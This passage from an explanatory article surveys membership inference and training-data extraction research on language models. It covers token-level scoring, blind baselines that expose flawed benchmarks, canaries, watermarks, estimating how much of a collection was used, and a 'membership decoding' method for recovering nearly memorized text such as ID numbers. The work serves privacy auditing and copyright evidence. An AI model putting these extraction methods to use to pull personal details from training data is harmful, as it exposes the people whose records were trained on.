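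Take a vocabulary of three tokens to which the references give probabilities of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, and the target 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If the first token is the true one, then in natural logarithms:

- First term: log(0.5 / 0.1) = 1.61
- KL divergence: 0.1 × log(0.1 / 0.5) + 0.6 × log(0.6 / 0.3) + 0.3 × log(0.3 / 0.2) = −0.16 + 0.42 + 0.12 = 0.38
- Score: 1.61 + 0.38 = 1.99

The score would be −0.32 if the second token were the true one, and −0.03 if the third were. The KL term is the same in all three cases. It shifts the scores so that their average, weighted by the references' probabilities, is zero at every step. A clearly positive score therefore means that the target favours the true token more than we would expect from the references.

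The main argument for scoring individual tokens is that a whole-text score can hide the part that matters. Imagine a 200-token medical note in which the five tokens of a patient's name score 2.0 each and the rest score 0.05. The note's average is about 0.10. A form letter in which every token scores 0.12 would rank above it, even though the letter contains nothing private.

Tao and Shokri found signs of this in a model fine-tuned (trained further after pretraining) on ai4privacy, a dataset of texts in which invented personal details are marked as private. Two of the ten texts with the highest average scores, one of them a French business plan, contained no private tokens. The highest-scoring text averaged 0.451 overall but 0.243 on its private tokens.

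Private tokens did not generally score higher than other tokens. In ai4privacy, their average was slightly lower. In the news articles, though, people's names had the highest average of any type of word, 0.156, compared with 0.095 for words that were not nouns. So it would be wrong to assume that models memorize private details especially well or badly. An auditor who knows where those details are can check them directly.

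Tao and Shokri also averaged the token scores to judge whole texts. On fine-tuned models, this gave slightly lower AUCs than ordinary InfoRMIA. They tested pretrained Pythia models on the version of MIMIR with the loosest overlap filter. Outside GitHub, the AUCs were between 0.48 and 0.52, and at a false positive rate of 1% the test identified 0.3% to 1.7% of members. They describe its performance as the strongest among the attacks they compared, but most of the advantage comes from GitHub, and for the 2.8-billion-parameter model the compression test did better on average (4.1% against 3.7%).

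The reference model was again part of the problem. For lack of a better one, they used a small Pythia model saved after one training step, which had learned almost nothing about which texts are easy to predict. So subtracting its loss from the target's gave nearly the same AUCs as using the target's loss alone.

### Why fine-tuned models leak more

The same family of tests does far better on fine-tuned models. The next table gives AUCs for LiRA on a pretrained model with 44 million parameters (Hayes and colleagues) and for InfoRMIA on fine-tuned models (Tao and Shokri).

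| Training | Passes over the data | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on web text | 1 | 0.620 |
| Pretraining on half of that text | 2 | 0.744 |
| Fine-tuning on news articles | 1 | 0.843 |
| Fine-tuning on news articles | 4 | 0.945 |
| Fine-tuning on ai4privacy | 1 | 0.644 |
| Fine-tuning on ai4privacy | 4 | 0.822 |

The two pretraining rows are the cleanest comparison, because the model processed the same total number of tokens both times. Training on half as many texts, twice each, raised the AUC from 0.620 to 0.744. Repetition can't be the whole explanation, though, because the news articles were more exposed after one pass than the web text was after two.

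Fine-tuning datasets are also much smaller than pretraining datasets (the news collection has 120,000 training articles). Fine-tuning comes last, and Hayes and colleagues found that texts a model saw late in training tended to be easier to detect than those it saw early. A tester can also fine-tune a few reference models on similar data, but can rarely pretrain them.

A high AUC on a fine-tuned model still needs careful interpretation, because the signals often also reflect how difficult or rare a text is, as Lu, Chi and colleagues point out in *In-Context Probing for Membership Inference in Fine-Tuned Language Models*. But a hospital that fine-tunes a model on its own notes has much more reason to worry about those notes than the near-chance results for Pythia suggest.

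## 2024 to 2026: showing what a model was trained on

Unlike a hospital testing its own model, authors and publishers rarely know what a model was trained on, because the developers of GPT-4, Gemini and even openly released models such as LLaMA have not disclosed their training data. Several lawsuits depend on what a model was trained on, including the New York Times's case against OpenAI and Getty Images' case against Stability AI.

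To rely on a membership test as evidence, a judge would need to know how often it wrongly indicates that a developer used a text. Estimating that error rate turned out to be the main difficulty.

### Benchmarks that gave away the date

Early results looked encouraging. In 2023, Weijia Shi and colleagues introduced Min-K%, which uses only a text's least likely tokens because a text from the training data should contain fewer very unlikely ones. On BookMIA, a benchmark of book excerpts, Min-K% had an AUC of 0.88 against GPT-3. The members came from books GPT-3 was known to have memorized, and the non-members from books first published in 2023 or later. In another benchmark, WikiMIA, the members came from Wikipedia pages about events before 2017 and the non-members from pages dated after the start of 2023.

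In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) told members from non-members using "blind" tests that never query the model. One of them flags a WikiMIA text as a member if every date in it is before 2023. At a false positive rate of 5%, it found 52.3% of the members, while the best published membership test, a refinement of Min-K%, found 43.2%. A simple classifier that counts words found 94.7%.

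The blind tests came out ahead on all eight benchmarks that Das and colleagues tried. The table gives six of them.

| Benchmark | Measure | Best membership test | Blind test |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | Members found at 5% false positives | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| BookMIA | AUC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| Wikipedia, before and after a cut-off | AUC | 0.796 | 0.799 |
| ArXiv, before and after a cut-off | AUC | 0.745 | 0.753 |
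| ArXiv, one month either side | Members found at 1% false positives | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| Gutenberg books | Members found at 1% false positives | 18.8% | 55.1% |

Some of these margins are tiny, and the BookMIA result is weaker than it looks. The blind classifier did well there partly because it learned particular authors' vocabulary, such as the names of their characters. When Das and colleagues split the data so that no author appeared in both the training and test sets, the classifier's AUC fell to 0.803, below the 0.88 for Min-K%. So Min-K% may well have picked up something from GPT-3, but the benchmark can't be used to measure how much.

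Moving the dates closer together helps but doesn't remove the problem. ArXiv papers from March 2023 were about 25 times as likely as those from February to contain "GPT-4" or a marker for a computer-vision conference, because GPT-4's release and the conference's deadline were both in March. Das and colleagues recommend testing on models whose developers split the data into training and test sets at random. Duan and colleagues had done this with Pythia, and Min-K% performed close to guessing on most sources.

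### Why a better benchmark would not be enough

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, go further. They argue that even a much better membership test could not prove that a commercial model was trained on a given article x. The error rate that matters to the accused developer is

false positive rate = Pr(test flags x), over models trained without x

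A publisher has only one model, so it can only measure how often the test flags other texts that were certainly not in the model's training data. This rate can be very different from the true false positive rate for x. Suppose half of all training runs without x produce a model with a low loss on x, while every other text left out of training always gets a high loss. The publisher would measure a false positive rate of zero, when the true rate for x is one half.

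Measuring the right quantity requires training the model repeatedly without the article. Hayes and colleagues could do that with their own small models, but outsiders lack the data, training procedure and money to do it with GPT-4.

A publisher may not find a good enough substitute. Texts published after the model's cut-off date have the problem that Das and colleagues found. Comparing texts from just before and just after the cut-off is fairer, but it doesn't cover older articles, and the official date may be wrong. A developer might also have collected one source a year before the rest, in which case none of the supposed members from that source were in the training data.

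*LLM Dataset Inference* (2024) combines membership scores across a whole dataset and compares them with the scores of held-out data. In tests on Pythia, this method identified the training data in every part of the Pile. An author could use unpublished drafts as the held-out data. Zhang and colleagues object that final versions differ from drafts and, more importantly, that publishing a text changes what other people write.

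In their hypothetical example, J.K. Rowling drew the name "Harry Potter" at random, and "Leo Osborne" was just as likely. A developer then removes every excerpt of the books from its training data but keeps the Wikipedia pages, reviews and fan sites. The model will still predict the text of the books better with "Harry Potter" in it than with "Leo Osborne", so the test will wrongly indicate that the model was trained on the books.

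This argument seems right about proof with a stated error rate. Membership scores may still carry information, and Zhang and colleagues still endorse them where the tester controls the training, for example to check a privacy defence. Some later work makes more modest claims. *idSCD* (2026), which looks for traces of a dataset in a model's internals, presents its results as "statistical evidence rather than definitive proof".

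### Planting a random text

Zhang and colleagues accept a membership test if the publisher chose the text at random beforehand. A news site could add a random nine-digit number to each article, hidden in the page's code where only a web crawler would find it. Such a planted text is called a canary. Later, the site computes the model's loss on the real number and on a large number of alternatives that it could have drawn instead. If the model never saw the real number, that number is as likely to come first as last. With N candidates in total,

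Pr(the real one is among the k lowest losses) ≤ k/N

If the real number is among the 10 lowest of 1,000, the chance of a false accusation is at most 1%. The test requires no retraining. The guarantee depends on the number being truly random and on nobody else copying it.

They also accept watermarks, which work in a similar way. A random key divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words, and the publisher phrases its text to use more of the green ones. A model trained on the text will also use green words slightly more often, and this can be detectable even if only 5% of its training text was watermarked.

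Both methods have to be set up in advance, so they don't help with a novel that has been online for ten years. A hospital also may not want anyone rewording its records.

*The Canary's Echo* (Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues, 2025) shows that canaries are also useful for measuring leakage. The group, which includes Shokri, tested whether synthetic text reveals the real text behind it. A company might fine-tune a model on private records, have it write similar ones, and release only those. The researchers fine-tuned Mistral-7B, an open model, on film reviews or news articles. For each of 1,000 canaries, they chose at random, with even odds, whether to put 12 copies in the training data. The tester saw only the synthetic text and used counts of which words followed which to work out how probable each canary was. As in RMIA, reference models showed how probable each canary would be even if it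 had not been in the training data.

When the canaries were ordinary reviews and news articles, this test had an AUC of 0.74 for the reviews and 0.68 for the articles. A tester who could query the model itself reached 0.91 for the reviews and 0.99 for the articles. The synthetic text hardly ever repeated more than a few words of a canary in a row, so a search for copied passages would have missed the leak.

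Auditors usually use canaries made of random-looking text because models memorize it best. But a model asked for a film review is unlikely to output a string of random tokens, and with such canaries the AUC fell almost to 0.5. An auditor could then wrongly conclude that the synthetic text was safe. Meeus and colleagues suggest canaries with an ordinary beginning and an unusual ending. These had the highest AUC on both datasets (0.76 and 0.72), although the gain over simpler canaries was small and did not persist at a false positive rate of 1%.

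### Estimating how much of a collection was used

A publisher with thousands of articles may care less about whether any one of them was used than about how many were used. US courts deciding fair use must also consider the "amount and substantiality of the portion used", under Section 107 of the Copyright Act.

Tong, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *How Much of My Dataset Did You Use?*, a group that again includes Shokri, estimate this share. Simply counting the texts that a membership test flags gives the wrong answer, because the test misses some members and flags some non-members. But if the two error rates are known, they can be corrected for. When a share s of the collection was used,

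share flagged = s × true positive rate + (1 − s) × false positive rate

and therefore

s = (share flagged − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate)

Suppose a test flags 30% of members and 10% of non-members, and it flags 14% of a publisher's collection. The estimated share of the collection used in training is (14 − 10) / (30 − 10), or 20%. If the collection has 1,000 articles and 200 were used, the test flags 60 of those 200 and 80 of the other 800, for a total of 140, or 14%. A test that is nearly useless for a single article can thus help estimate how much of a large collection was used.

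The tester gets the two rates by training at least one reference model on a random half of the collection and seeing how often the test flags each half. In experiments with six combinations of image classifier and dataset, the average error at the least favourable share was between 5 and 18 percentage points with one reference model, and between 1 and 7 points with 42. Tong and colleagues give the maximum error as under 10 points, which was true of five of the six combinations with a single reference model.

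They also fine-tuned GPT-2 on the opening parts of books published in 2023, which were too recent to be in its original training data. The table gives the average error in percentage points.

| Share of the book used | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting flags | 33.5 | 24.0 | 12.0 | 4.4 | 12.9 | 24.5 |
| With the correction | 16.8 | 15.7 | 8.3 | 3.2 | 4.5 | 5.7 |

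The correction helps at every level, but it is least accurate for books the model never saw, where the average error is 17 points. This is a problem for anyone who wants to use the estimate to accuse a developer.

The objection by Zhang and colleagues applies to this method. Pooling many texts answers part of it, since a model's chance behavior on one text matters little among thousands. But the tester estimates the rates from imitations of the target model, and they still have to be right for the target itself. In the example above, if the target's false positive rate were actually 14% instead of 10%, the right answer would be that the developer used none of the texts. A larger collection would make the wrong estimate look more precise without revealing the mistake. Tong and colleagues assume that the tester knows how the target was trained, which is reasonable for an auditor with the developer's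 cooperation but much less so for a publisher suing the developer.

Łapacz, Pawlak and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset Usage Inference without Shadow Models or Held-out Data*, also consider current methods impractical for large models and real ownership disputes. They replace reference models with artificially generated non-members. This worked reliably on large image generators and needs far less computation, but much the same difficulty remains, because the artificial non-members must be close enough to real unseen data.

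### Recovering text that a model almost reproduces

Zhang and colleagues also accept extraction as proof. The usual method is to give the model the opening of a document and let it continue by greedy decoding, which takes the most likely token at every step. A single wrong token can make the rest of the output diverge from the document.

Chen and Shokri (2026), in *LLMs Leak Training Data Beyond Verbatim Memorization*, measure how close a model comes to reproducing a training text by counting the corrections it needs. Suppose a training document contains "Alice's ID is 123 456 789". Given the text up to and including the 6, the model continues with 666 instead of 789. If the first of those three digits is corrected to 7, the model gets the 8 and the 9 right, so it needs one correction in three tokens. In general, a text has a "k/n-correction" if k of its last n tokens are not the model's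 first choice given the true text before them. Greedy decoding recovers only texts with k = 0.

They applied this to the last ten tokens of each of 7,000 members from MIMIR. Pythia-6.9b reproduced 10.5% of these endings verbatim and came one or two tokens short on another 18.7%. The verbatim share ranged from 44.2% for GitHub to 1.3% for PubMed Central.

Chen and Shokri call all the texts that need corrections "partially memorized", which probably overstates the memorization. Any good model will correctly guess many tokens of a text it has never seen, especially in code, and Chen and Shokri did not make the same count for non-members.

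To recover the texts that are just out of reach, they use a membership test at every step, a method they call membership decoding. It takes the target's 20 most likely tokens and picks the one with the highest score:

score = 2p / (1.5q + 0.5)

Here p is the token's probability under the target and q is its probability under a reference model, a Pythia with only 70 million parameters. Suppose the target gives a common word 0.45 and the true word 0.40, while the reference gives them 0.40 and 0.05. Greedy decoding picks the common word. Membership decoding picks the true word, because it scores 1.39 and the common word scores 0.82. The constant 0.5 stops very rare tokens from being picked just because q is close to zero. A plain ratio of p to q lacks this protection, and it recovered practically nothing, even from the verbatim group.

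On Pythia-6.9b, membership decoding recovered 9.1% of the texts that were one token short and 0.2% of those two tokens short. But it kept only 87.1% of the verbatim group, because it sometimes rejects a correct token for being too predictable. These percentages are averages over the seven sources. Greedy decoding recovered about 733 of the 7,000 texts, and membership decoding lost about 72 of those and gained about 55 others.

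The method does not extract more text overall than greedy decoding, but it can recover some texts that greedy decoding would class as safe. An attacker who ran both methods would have the right ending among two candidates for about 788 texts, but would not know which candidate was right.

The attacker needs the text's actual opening, the target model's token probabilities, and a reference model that splits text into the same tokens. In these experiments, the opening was usually more than 100 tokens long. Needing it is a serious obstacle for someone looking for a stranger's ID number, but a publisher testing for its own article already has it. A developer can make the attack harder by returning fewer probabilities, or none.

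### Extraction as evidence of copying

Extraction avoids the need for a retrained model because a long, unusual passage is very unlikely to appear by chance. Zhang and colleagues put this roughly as

false positive rate ≲ number of prompts tried / number of plausible continuations

Continuing "1 2 3 4" with "5 6 7 8" does not prove that a model was trained on that sequence, since there is only one plausible continuation. The New York Times had stronger evidence because it could show that ChatGPT continued the opening of a news report about bounties on soldiers in Afghanistan word for word, although a writer could have continued it in many other ways. Nobody can count the plausible continuations exactly, and they are not all equally likely, so the formula is only a rough guide. A common rule of thumb is to require a match of at least 50 tokens. By that standard, the ten-token endings in Chen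 and Shokri's main experiment are too short to prove much, although their method also recovered 6% of 49-token endings on a smaller Pythia model.

A model's ability to discuss a book is much weaker evidence that it was trained on that book. Some authors who sued OpenAI pointed out that ChatGPT could summarize their books, but it could have learned to do so from Wikipedia or reviews. Even a word-for-word paragraph may come from a quotation on a website. That explanation becomes less plausible as the recovered text gets longer, and it would be hard to believe for most of a book. In that case, a copy of the book must have been in the training data in some form, though the developer didn't necessarily get it from the publisher.

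The amount of text that can be extracted from a model is still a poor measure of how much text it was trained on. Hayes and colleagues found that a model can be trained on a text and yet be very unlikely to reproduce it. A developer therefore can't use a failed extraction to show that it left a book out of the training data.
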